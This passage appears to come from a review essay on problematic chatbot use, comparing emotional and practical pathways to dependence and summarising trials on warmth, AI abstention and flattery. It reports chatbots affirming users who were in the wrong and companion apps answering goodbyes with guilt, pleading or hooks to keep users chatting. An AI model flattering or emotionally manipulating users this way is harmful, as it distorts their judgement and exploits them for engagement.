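Differences in how reliably the pathways are measured can also affect which one looks stronger. Random error in a questionnaire usually weakens its associations with other variables. In the same survey, the scale for perceived misinformation had a reliability of 0.86 and the scale for trust only 0.65, which may be one reason why the trust chain was weaker. If researchers measured attachment with a well-tested scale and reliance with three hastily written questions, the emotional pathway could look stronger just because attachment was measured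 more reliably.

### When a tool becomes a confidant

Comparing the pathways makes most sense if they are separate, but often they may not be. Dagnino and colleagues note that people who start using AI for practical reasons may gradually become emotionally involved without realising it. For example, a student might ask ChatGPT for a revision timetable and mention that she is panicking about the exam. If the reply is kind as well as useful, she may start the next conversation by talking about her panic.

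*Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites research in which students used chatbots mainly for academic work, but many also found them comforting or "friend-like", particularly under stress. *She’s Like a Person but Better* (2025) compares highly engaged users of ChatGPT and Replika, using a survey of 204 people and 30 interviews. ChatGPT users were more cautious about AI, but both products shifted between the roles of assistant and companion, often beyond their intended purpose.

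Good answers may encourage a bond with the chatbot. In *Unpacking the dual-path trust mechanism driving students' continuance intention toward campus GenAI*, students who rated a chatbot's information highly had more trust in it as a system (β = 0.538) and more of the kind of trust people place in another person (β = 0.433). *The effects of responsiveness, perceived warmth, and anthropomorphism on university students' use* likewise links accurate, efficient feedback to greater use through attachment. Neither study measured problematic use, but both make it harder to assume, as Huang and Huang appear to in their model, that quality matters only for functional attachment.

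*从准社交互动到依恋* ("From parasocial interaction to attachment") proposes that these changes happen in three phases. People first use AI as a tool, then begin to treat it as a social partner while remaining aware that it is not human, and finally depend on it for emotional security. The model is conceptual and does not require every user to reach the last phase; many programmers, for example, have presumably stayed in the first for years.

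Practical and emotional use may also begin together. *The adaptive ecological trap*, an interview study of adolescents, places both in the same stage, when young people under pressure look for quick relief. A boy in his last year of school had AI do most of the work on his essays and described himself as an "optimization engineer" who polished the results. A younger girl told AI about worries that she thought would get her a lecture from her parents. If pressure leads to both kinds of use, the two will be correlated even if neither causes the other.

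Zhang and colleagues provide the best evidence for a change over time. They found that people who used Character.AI more intensively used it more for companionship a year later. But Character.AI is built for characters and role play, so these people did not start with a work tool. Suh and colleagues come closer to testing a shift from practical to emotional use. They measured practical motives a year before problematic use and found that emotional use accounted for most of the link between the two, which they interpret as a drift towards emotional purposes. However, they measured purposes and problematic use in the same follow-up survey, so emotional use may have begun after the problem or been there from the start.

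Crossover can make a standard dual-path model misleading. Suppose that relying on a chatbot leads people to become attached to it (0.50), that attachment leads to compulsive use (0.40), and that reliance has no other effect. If a model treats the two as parallel mediators, the estimated path from reliance to compulsive use will be zero. Researchers may then conclude that reliance is harmless, although it contributes 0.50 × 0.40, or 0.20, through attachment. This could have produced Huang and Huang's result. Testing that explanation would require a model with a path from functional to emotional attachment, and evidence about which came first.

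The reverse is also possible. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot every evening may start asking it to write her emails and make decisions for her, and end up unable to do either without it.

### A design that could separate the pathways

A better study would recruit people who had only recently started using chatbots, for work as well as for company, and survey them at least three times. Each survey would measure loneliness, perceived usefulness, attachment, reliance and loss of control. The researchers could then test whether lonely people became more attached by the second survey and whether those who had become more attached found it harder to stop by the third. In the same model, they would test whether perceived usefulness predicted later reliance, whether reliance predicted later loss of control, and whether attachment and reliance predicted each other over time.

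Because some people are always lonelier or more reliant than others, the analysis should separate each person's usual level from changes around it, comparing a person's more reliant months with the same person's less reliant months. Running more than three surveys would make this comparison more dependable. The spacing of the surveys also matters, because relief after a bad day may last an hour, which a yearly survey would miss, while lost confidence in one's writing might take months to develop. Adding short daily diaries between the main surveys could capture both.

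At least one outcome measure should not depend on a questionnaire. Participants could agree to go without chatbots for a week and let the researchers check whether they logged in. A relapse would be better evidence of lost control than agreement with "I use AI too much", and a general tendency to agree with statements could not cause a relapse. People who need a chatbot for work would have to be exempt during working hours, because their use then would reflect their employer's requirements.

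Even in a long study of this kind, researchers could mistake the effects of an outside event for a pathway. A divorce, for example, might leave someone lonely, attached to a chatbot and behind at work all in the same month. To address this, researchers could run an experiment that randomly assigns people to one of four versions of a chatbot, each with a warm or neutral tone and giving either complete answers or only hints. They would measure attachment and reliance after some weeks, then ask everyone to stop using the chatbot for a week.

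If the emotional pathway is right, people with a warm chatbot should become more attached to it and find it harder to go a week without it. If the rational pathway is right, people who receive complete answers should come to rely on the chatbot more and also find the week harder. Greater attachment among people who received complete answers in a neutral tone would indicate crossover between the pathways. If warmth and complete answers together made stopping harder than their separate effects would predict, this would suggest that the pathways strengthen each other.

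The experiment would show the effect of the chatbot's design, but not that attachment or reliance explains it. A warm chatbot might also be more entertaining, and people could miss the entertainment. Researchers would therefore also need to measure other possible explanations, and to measure attachment separately from the problematic use it is supposed to cause. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a randomised trial, treated emotional dependence and problematic use as separate outcomes.

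## What randomised trials show about cause

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people by chance to different conditions, such as using a warm chatbot or a cold one. Chance makes the groups similar at the start in loneliness, impulsiveness and everything else. If the groups later differ by more than luck would explain, the researchers can attribute the difference to what they assigned.

Random assignment supports causal conclusions only about what the researchers assigned. If participants choose how long to chat, comparing those who chat longer with those who chat less shows only a correlation, even within a trial.

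### Voice, text and topic

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice with a professional manner, or a more expressive, engaging voice. They also assigned the type of conversation. Some people chose their own topics, some got a daily personal prompt, such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for, and some got a daily non-personal prompt, such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

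The researchers measured loneliness, time spent socialising with people, emotional dependence (distress at separation from the chatbot and a sense of needing it) and problematic use. The study's revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. The engaging voice and the personal prompts did not raise emotional dependence or problematic use, as they should have if warmth and intimacy quickly made people dependent.

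The first version, from March 2025, had reported several effects. People who used voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, and people who had personal conversations were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who had open-ended ones. These results compared people who had spent equal time with the chatbot, but the assigned format affected how much time they spent. People averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Comparing people who spent six minutes a day therefore meant comparing typical users of the engaging voice with unusually keen users of text. Keen users may score higher on dependence in any format, which would make voice look protective when it was not. The later null result is safer to rely on.

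Time spent chatting was much more consistently associated with the outcomes. People who chatted longer each day ended the month lonelier, socialised less, and reported more emotional dependence and problematic use, even after the analysis adjusted for their starting scores. Long conversations may have caused some of this. But participants chose how long to chat beyond the required five minutes, and a person whose relationship broke down in the second week might both chat more and become lonelier, which adjusting for starting scores would not account for.

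Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it can't show the effect of using one compared with not using one. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the groups over the month, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain this. Participants also used the chatbots very little, averaging 5.32 minutes a day, barely above the minimum. The heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. After the first week, the mean score for problematic use was 1.20 on a scale that starts at 1, so most participants reported almost none.

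For the emotional pathway, the trial suggests that an expressive voice or a personal topic is not enough to make most people dependent within a month of short conversations. It provides less evidence about the rational pathway, because discussing the history of technology at a researcher's request is quite unlike having a chatbot write an essay that is due tomorrow, and participants did not have to rely on the answers.

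### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) controlled warmth far more precisely. A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained an additional list, called a steering vector, for one of the middle layers of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B. Adding the vector to the model's own numbers makes relationship-seeking replies more likely, with humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and growing self-disclosure. Subtracting it makes replies cold and formal. Multiplying the vector by a larger or smaller number changes the dose.

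A written instruction to "be warm" would have been simpler than steering, but users can override it. In simulated tests, a request such as "act more like a tool" moved instructed models by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, but moved strongly steered models by less than a quarter of a point.

The main trial recruited 2,028 UK adults, representative of the census by age, gender and race. They talked with a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each was randomly assigned one of five settings for the model's warmth, from −1 (coldest) through 0 (unsteered) to +1 (warmest). The trial also randomised whether they discussed emotional topics or UK policy, and whether the model had access to earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% finished, and dropout was similar across groups.

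People became more attached to the warm versions than to the cold ones. On 100-point scales, warmth raised the sense of being understood by about 10 points, sadness at the end of the week's conversations by 6, and reliance and self-disclosure by 2 to 3 points each. It also raised people's stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future by about 6 points. It did not make the chatbot seem more helpful (a difference of 0.2 points). So people can become attached to a warm chatbot without finding it more useful, which supports treating the emotional pathway as separate.

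Conversation topic affected reliance on the AI more than the AI's warmth did. Reliance here meant wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and acting on what it had said. People assigned to emotional conversations scored nearly 9 points higher on reliance than those assigned to discuss policy, and the gap grew over the month. The AI's memory of earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes.

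In this trial, engagement, attachment, seeing the AI as a friend and demand for future companionship all peaked at the moderate setting of +0.5 and fell at +1. With many addictive substances, by contrast, a larger dose generally brings more dependence. Kirk and colleagues compare this drop to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at a robot that looks almost human. Effusive affection from a machine may put people off.

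The researchers also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025. The median 2025 model matched a setting of about +0.28, between unsteered Llama and the peak. This suggests that even assistants not marketed as companions may already be fairly close to the level of warmth that produces the most attachment. The comparison is rough because the trial tested only five settings of one model and another AI model assigned the scores. Models released in 2026 may also behave differently.

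Steering changed the model's sycophancy, or tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as well as its warmth. On a standard test, the rate of sycophancy rose from 37% at a setting of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. Some participants may therefore have become attached to being agreed with. This attachment would still be an effect of the chatbot's behaviour, but a company that wanted to reduce it would need to know which behaviour to change.

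The researchers found no sign that this attachment improved people's lives. After four weeks, the difference in emotional health between the warm and cold groups was 0.00 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. For social health, which combined loneliness and social connection, the difference was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These narrow intervals rule out a large average benefit or harm from warmth over a month. Warm chatbots improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by about 2.5 points out of 100 more than cold ones, but this effect shrank over the weeks.

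People who discussed emotional topics with the AI ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy (−0.06 standard deviations). Compared with 1,506 people in a separate study who had used the same AI only once, those who discussed emotional topics did no worse over the month, and those who discussed policy did slightly better. If that comparison is sound, the difference arose more because discussing policy helped than because discussing emotions did harm. However, Kirk and colleagues did not randomise people between the two studies, so the groups may have differed from the start.

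### Wanting and liking

Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the drive to seek it again. They usually go together, but Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge argued that they can separate in drug addiction, where repeated use makes a person want the drug more even though they enjoy it the same amount or less. A chatbot user with this pattern would keep opening the app for conversations that had become dull. Hailey's demands for admissions predictions that upset her look somewhat similar.

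Kirk and colleagues also looked for a separation between liking and wanting. They measured liking by asking people to rate how likeable and engaging the AI was after each conversation. They measured wanting with one weekly item: "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week."

People rated warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Ratings of the warm chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19 per session, or nearly 4. So more than half of the narrowing came from people growing to like the cold chatbots, and liking for the warm ones fell only slightly.

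Sadness at the end of the week's conversations rose by about 2 points a week across all settings. It rose faster with warm chatbots, but judging by the published coefficient, the average warm and cold settings differed by less than one point a week. The increase came mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the AI. People can be sad when anything pleasant or familiar ends, so this sadness is a weak measure of the urge to go back.

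The researchers also estimated whether each person's liking and wanting had risen or fallen, and sorted people into four profiles. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, shows the percentages expected if changes in liking and wanting were unrelated.

| Profile | Liking | Wanting | Observed | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned engagement | Up | Up | 45.2% | 40.2% |
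| Aligned disengagement | Down | Down | 18.1% | 13.1% |
| Healthy satiation | Up | Down | 13.8% | 18.8% |
| Signs of dependency | Down | Up | 23.0% | 28.0% |

The profiles depend only on the direction of change, so someone whose liking slipped from 70 to 69 while their sadness rose from 20 to 21 would count in the last row. If nobody really changed and every rating varied at random, about a quarter of people would land in each row, so noise alone could produce a group of this size. The observed 23.0% is also lower than the 28.0% expected if liking and wanting were unrelated, because the two tended to rise and fall together in this sample. For these reasons, and because the profile doesn't measure loss of control or harm, the last row does not show that 23% of people became addicted in a month.

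Comparing the assigned groups is more informative, because random wandering should affect them all about equally. The researchers compared people who discussed emotional topics with a warm chatbot with people who discussed policy with a cold one. The odds of the dependency profile were 1.70 times as high in the first group, which they express as one extra case for every 11 people exposed. One in 11 is 9.1 percentage points, and odds are the risk divided by one minus the risk. The two risks that fit both figures are about 18% and 27%:

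cold and political: 0.18 ÷ 0.82 = 0.22

warm and emotional: 0.27 ÷ 0.73 = 0.37

0.37 ÷ 0.22 = about 1.7

About 18% of the people who debated public policy with a deliberately cold chatbot showed "signs of dependency", which is another reason to doubt that label. Warmth alone had a smaller effect, raising the share from roughly 21% to 25%, or one extra case per 23 people.

The increase from 18% to 27% is probably real (p = 0.002, though the test was one-sided, meaning it looked for an effect in only one direction). It may reflect changes in liking more than changes in wanting. Ratings of the warm, emotional conversations started high and had further to fall, whereas people grew to like the cold chatbot and so could not fit the profile. The trial still provides causal evidence that a chatbot's warmth can increase attachment, an early step of the emotional pathway. It could not test the last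 step, compulsive use, because the researchers set the number and approximate length of the conversations.

### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of taking AI assistants away from people who used them. They recruited 625 people in the United States who had had a ChatGPT account for at least a month and used it for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 of them to go without AI assistants for 14 days and a control group of 319 to do so for only one day. The one-day abstention was meant to make the two groups' expectations more alike and to keep people in the study.

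A browser extension blocked 36 AI services. It also checked each person's list of ChatGPT conversations, including those held on a phone, for messages sent during the ban. Participants answered surveys before, during and after the two weeks, and kept short daily records of whom they had seen and how long they had worked.

Productivity was the most frequent purpose for 84.4% of these users, and only 3.2% of the conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. This trial is therefore closer to the rational pathway than the other two trials are, although it measured loneliness.

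Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day control group (p = 0.028). This is a small effect. If the groups had started out equally lonely, a randomly chosen person from the 14-day group would be less lonely than one from the control group about 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference was 0.16 (p = 0.016), but this figure comes from a different analysis of the 442 people who answered the later survey, so it does not establish that the effect grew.

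The 14-day group also reported more social support and more in-person contact, and the difference in daily interactions widened as the ban went on. Their working time, emotional state and general wellbeing did not change significantly, so abstaining seems to have changed people's social lives a little without making them happier overall.

At the later survey, the 14-day group scored 0.12 standard deviations lower on problematic use than the control group, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.079). The published figures imply a confidence interval from about −0.26 to 0.01, so a modest reduction and almost no effect are both quite plausible. Both groups reported less problematic use than before the trial, perhaps because repeatedly answering questions about a habit makes people think about it.

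Abstainers also said they were still using AI less than the control group, but the ChatGPT records that 326 people agreed to share showed no significant difference. Either people overestimated how much they had changed, or the change didn't show up in the records, which covered fewer people and only ChatGPT.

Two weeks after the ban, the 14-day group also felt more competent and more autonomous than the control group, by 0.18 standard deviations each. This is relevant to the loss of confidence that the rational pathway predicts, because people who have managed without a chatbot may learn that they can. But neither difference was significant when the ban ended, and Zhao and colleagues asked people how competent they felt but did not test their skills.

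The trial has some weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and the 14-day group could earn $80 for complying, against $5.71 for the control group. People paid to live without AI may expect to become more sociable and answer accordingly. Dropout was also higher in the control group, where 74% completed the survey at the end of the ban, compared with 86% of the 14-day group. Weighting the results to allow for this produced similar estimates, but weighting can correct only for differences the researchers measured.

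The entry requirement is a larger obstacle to learning about problematic use. The trial accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which excluded anyone who would refuse even $400 because they could not do their job or bear their evenings without a chatbot. The requirement was practical, since people unwilling to stop for $40 would probably have broken the rules. But it may have kept out the most dependent users, and the effect on them could be larger, smaller or in the opposite direction.

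As far as the researchers could tell, 81% of the people in the 14-day group who completed the survey at the end of the ban had complied throughout. This suggests that most of these regular users could stop for two weeks with a payment and a blocked browser.

### Displacement of human contact

Zhao and colleagues explain their result by displacement, in which a technology replaces contact with people. In the simplest version, chatbot use takes up time that a person could have spent with friends. A chatbot can also replace people as a source of help. A person who asks ChatGPT for a recipe has no reason to phone their mother for it, so they also miss whatever else the two would have talked about.

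In about 8% of their written answers, abstainers said they had turned to friends, relatives or colleagues for something they would otherwise have asked AI. Around 42% described better social interactions, and about as many reported little or no change. A statistical analysis also linked more and better socialising after one week to less loneliness at the end. But the researchers had not randomised socialising, so people who were already becoming less lonely may have socialised more.

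If chatbots do replace help from other people, the rational pathway could lead into the emotional one. Someone who uses a chatbot only for tasks could have fewer reasons to talk to people and become slightly lonelier, creating the unmet need that starts the emotional pathway. No study has followed people through this whole sequence.

Trials that add a chatbot to people's lives have found less displacement. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 adults to either chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three.

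The same trial qualifies the first step of the emotional pathway. The more people wanted company at the start, the more humanlike they found Replika (a correlation of 0.40), but loneliness had almost no correlation with how humanlike they found it (0.03). Lonely people may have given up on company, or may not want it from a machine. People who found Replika more humanlike thought it had affected their relationships more, mostly for the better, but their social health scores did not change to match.

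Habit may explain the conflict with Zhao and colleagues' result. An extra ten minutes a day is easy to fit around time with friends, whereas people who have relied on ChatGPT for a year or two may have stopped asking others for help. In the abstention trial, loneliness fell further among people who had held their accounts longer, but daily time with AI made no difference. This supports the explanation only weakly, because early adopters may differ from later ones in many other ways. Zhang and colleagues' survey of Character.AI users also linked chatbot use to less time with people, but it did not randomly assign use.

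A chatbot might also change how people feel about human company without reducing the amount of it. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, a three-week trial with 1,364 US adults. They assigned participants to a sycophantic AI that affirmed their views, a neutral AI, a challenging AI or no AI conversations. Those in the AI groups each had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas.

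Users of the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their real social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, an effect of 0.20 standard deviations), though they spent no less time with other people. They were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to close friends and family. Feeling understood seems to have been central. Users of the neutral AI felt noticeably better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, but this difference nearly disappeared among users of the sycophantic AI.

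In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic AI led participants to expect that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the matter enough. People who feel this way might not call someone close to them, but the experiment did not track what participants did afterwards.

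These effects are small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure. Ibrahim and colleagues also chose dilemmas in which the user was considering something unwise, where flattery would differ most from neutral advice, so flattery might have less effect in everyday conversations. In the three-week trial, people with weaker social networks were no more affected than others on the main outcomes, which fits poorly with the emotional pathway as surveys describe it. If flattery makes a chatbot more attractive than people, it may do so for users who are not especially isolated.

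Using AI also seems to make people more willing to choose it again. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Those who had wanted a human did not find the AI better, but talking to it still made them more willing to choose it next time. The researchers also examined preferences in the 28-day trial with OpenAI, where daily conversations made people more inclined to discuss personal matters with AI and less inclined to discuss them with humans, but only when the conversations turned personal.

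The 28-day trial detected no significant effect on emotional dependence, but participants' preferences shifted toward chatbots. This shift may be harmless, though it is worth monitoring because Fröbel and colleagues' surveys linked preference for a chatbot to poor self-control.

A chatbot's measured effect also depends on the alternative it is compared with. beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* describes a preregistered study that compared repeated contact with a supportive chatbot and with an unfamiliar person. If a stranger helps more, as the headline reports, a chatbot could leave someone no lonelier than before but still keep them from contact that would have helped more, though a person with nobody to text may lose nothing by using one.

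### How close the trials come to compulsive use

Trials that measured habits or dependence in new users have found little of either. Suh and colleagues drew their participants from a five-week experiment in 2024, in which 89 people used an assigned chatbot for at least ten minutes a day to talk through struggles, manage stress and build an emotional connection, while 60 carried on as usual. They report that the chatbot group became more attached to the AI and saw more empathy in it, but that neither group showed a measurable rise in dependence.

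Four weeks after their trial, Guingrich and Graziano checked whether participants had continued their assigned activity. They had predicted that Replika would be no more habit-forming than word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that the word games were more habit-forming. This counts against the idea that companion chatbots are habit-forming for anyone who tries them. It is weaker evidence about people who seek out these chatbots, because the researchers recruited participants through a general survey platform and assigned them an activity.

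The trials could also have missed a rare outcome. Kirk and colleagues had about 400 people at each setting. If a warm chatbot made 1% of users unable to stop within a month, that would be about four people per setting, too few to change the average noticeably. Real products reach hundreds of millions of people, so the same rate would affect millions.

Another limit is that the trials lasted only two to five weeks, while the software developer whom Treuer and Incze treated got into difficulty over several months and Hailey over two years. Researchers also can't ethically set out to make people addicted. Kirk and colleagues monitored participants' welfare, gave them a button to report harm and ended with a long debriefing, all of which would tend to prevent addiction.

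None of these trials produced or treated compulsive use at a clinical level. Zhao and colleagues came closest to testing a treatment, but they did not select people who had tried to cut down and failed. It is unknown whether two weeks away from a chatbot would help such people or whether they would relapse once the break ended.

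## Reducing problematic use

Efforts to reduce problematic use can change the chatbot, the user's habits or the rules companies must follow. Most of the evidence concerns an early step on one of the pathways, such as attachment or a wish to return, so a measure that works at that step may still not help someone who cannot stop. The measure also has to suit the person. A less affectionate ChatGPT would probably not have stopped Hailey from asking for another revision, and advice to write his own first drafts would not help the man with five virtual lovers.

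### Flattery

Chatbots often approve of what users do, and people like them for it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts in which other readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

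Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects of such approval. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to a sycophantic version felt 25% more in the right than those who talked to a critical version, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They were also 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again for similar questions.

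Despite the paper's title, that last result is weak evidence of dependence, because it comes from one question about future use. The comparison may also overstate the appeal of flattery. In the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers instructed the critical version to treat the person's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and some participants may simply have disliked being told off. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and say that people often took neutral replies as approval.

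Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. In a separate experiment with 391 people, the sycophantic chatbot scored higher than the neutral one for emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations) and validation (0.73), but not significantly higher for practical advice or new perspectives. Flattery therefore seems to act mainly on the emotional pathway, and a company could reduce it without making the chatbot's advice less informative.

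Developers would need to change which actions the chatbot approves of, not just its tone. In the experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, approval swayed people's judgement about equally whether the reply was friendly or machine-like, and whether they believed it came from a person or an AI.

Companies have little commercial reason to make that change. They train models partly on users' ratings, and people in the live experiment rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality. Users who want approval may also switch to a competitor. Making an effusive chatbot only somewhat less warm could even increase attachment, which peaked at a moderate setting in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

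### Simulated need, memory and constant availability

A companion that claims to need its user gives them a reason to stay even when they want to leave. Shen and colleagues found 11 entries about this kind of emotional manipulation. One user objected to the "we" in Character.AI's account-deletion message and thought it would make children reconsider deleting the app. Companies could remove such messages with little loss to users. A deletion page has to warn people that they will lose their chats, but it can do so without mentioning love.

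The case for limiting memory is weaker. Shen and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's memory of past conversations strengthens the feeling of being understood, but in Kirk and colleagues' trial, memory made little difference to most outcomes. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt increasingly understood even though the chatbots kept no record of earlier conversations. Removing memory would also make a chatbot less useful for long projects, and someone attached to a companion chatbot might feel they had lost it.

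Constant availability matters on both pathways because a chatbot conversation has no natural end. A company could let users choose a closing time before they start a conversation. Users may cancel the limit when it takes effect if that is easy to do, but a limit they cannot cancel might shut out someone who needs urgent help. A sensible version would keep crisis information available after closing time.

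### Appeals at goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot, especially after a long conversation, which signals to the app that they are about to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular companion apps respond. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said goodbye. The researchers looked for emotional manipulation in the replies to the goodbye.

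The audit found manipulation in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies, so a companion app can evidently work without them. The audit does not show whether the other companies intended the manipulation, since a language model playing a character may produce a clingy goodbye without specific instructions.

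To test whether these replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the manipulative replies or a slightly different neutral one, and rated on a 100-point scale how likely they would be to stop using the app.

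| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time (seconds) | Average messages sent | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complaint that the user has not answered | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
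| Plea that the companion needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The paper reports that engagement increased by up to 14 times, but the most effective reply added only 82 seconds on average. The participants were paid and had a single conversation, so the experiment cannot show whether such replies make people return more often or lose control of their use over several months.

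The hint kept people in the conversation by making them curious, while the other replies made some people angry enough to write back and object. People did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had continued, and in about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave, often politely.

The hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, so its effect does not seem to depend on attachment. The hint might therefore prolong use on either pathway. A work assistant that ends every answer by offering another version could have a similar effect on someone like Hailey, although De Freitas and colleagues did not test this.

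The table also shows why companies may not correct the problem themselves. The hint kept people longest and, unlike pleading and restraint, did not make them more inclined to quit the app. A rule against guilt or clinginess would also miss the hint. It would be simpler to require that a chatbot accept a goodbye and add nothing that invites a reply, unless the goodbye suggests the person may harm themselves. In that case, the chatbot should offer help.

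Namvarpour and colleagues propose CARE, a framework for designing teenagers' chatbots, which has four principles: ease of exit, attention to the full range of a teenager's needs, awareness of attachment, and respectful empathy. The framework draws on what teenagers wrote about their own use, so it is a reasonable guide to what designers should test, but it is not evidence that the resulting designs reduce harm.

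### Break reminders and less relational defaults

A break reminder may help someone who has lost track of time, whichever pathway they are on. A reminder every three hours, the interval in California's law, would never reach many people whose use is problematic. The student who chats from midnight to two in the morning would not see it, and he already knows he should stop. If reminders appear often enough to reach him, other people may learn to dismiss them without reading.

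Reminders would be better tied to a limit the user has set, such as a bedtime or a maximum number of revisions. Feedback on how much help a person has requested may be useful for addressing reliance, as it was in the fractions experiment by Maier and colleagues. However, those participants were practising a skill, and the same feedback might only irritate someone who delegates for good reasons. It could also give an anxious person another thing to check.

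Making chatbots less relational by default addresses the emotional pathway. The chatbot would not claim to have feelings or a life of its own unless the user chose a more personal style. Kirk and colleagues' trial supports this approach, because people became less attached to cold versions than to warm ones and were no worse off emotionally after a month. But the people most drawn to a warm companion are probably the most likely to change the setting. Removing the choice would take comfort from people like the widower, whose use does him no harm.

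Companies can test for some of these problems before they release a model. In October 2025, when OpenAI published its estimate of emotional attachment to ChatGPT, it said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. Such a test can show whether a model encourages users to prefer it to other people. But it assesses only the model's replies, so a model could pass even if some users slept badly or failed to cut down on their use. A test of emotional reliance would also miss users who compulsively ask for another draft.

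### Matching the remedy to the reason

Human contact is the obvious remedy for someone who uses a chatbot because they are lonely. One person in the study by Shen and colleagues deleted the app, contacted old friends and made new ones, and found these relationships gratifying. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that people who engaged more with chatbots spent less time with others. People also seem to want different things from humans and machines. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people what support they would want in a personal situation. They wanted emotional support much more from someone close than from an AI (a difference of 0.77 standard deviations), but there was no significant difference for practical advice.

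Advice to "see more people" can backfire for someone who fears being judged, because a bad evening at a party may send them straight back to the chatbot. Phoning one trusted person is a better start, and rehearsing the call with a chatbot may help, as long as they then make the call. People used to a flattering chatbot may also find friends demanding at first, so it is worth warning them.

For people who use chatbots for role play, a substitute activity may help more than the company of other people. Some users who had quit or reduced their use recommended activities that kept part of the story. One suggested cooking new recipes if the characters were chefs, or taking up a sport if they were athletes. Reports of these substitutes are mostly favourable, but people whose substitutes failed may have been less likely to write about them. For a maladaptive daydreamer, writing the same story by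 hand might continue the problem without the chatbot.

Someone who relies on a chatbot for work can attempt the task before asking for help, and then ask for a hint or criticism instead of a finished answer. This preserves practice, and in experiments by Liu, Christian and colleagues, people who asked for hints did better later. It makes sense to begin with tasks where a poor result would not matter much, because an analyst who starts with an urgent report may fail and conclude that she needs the chatbot.

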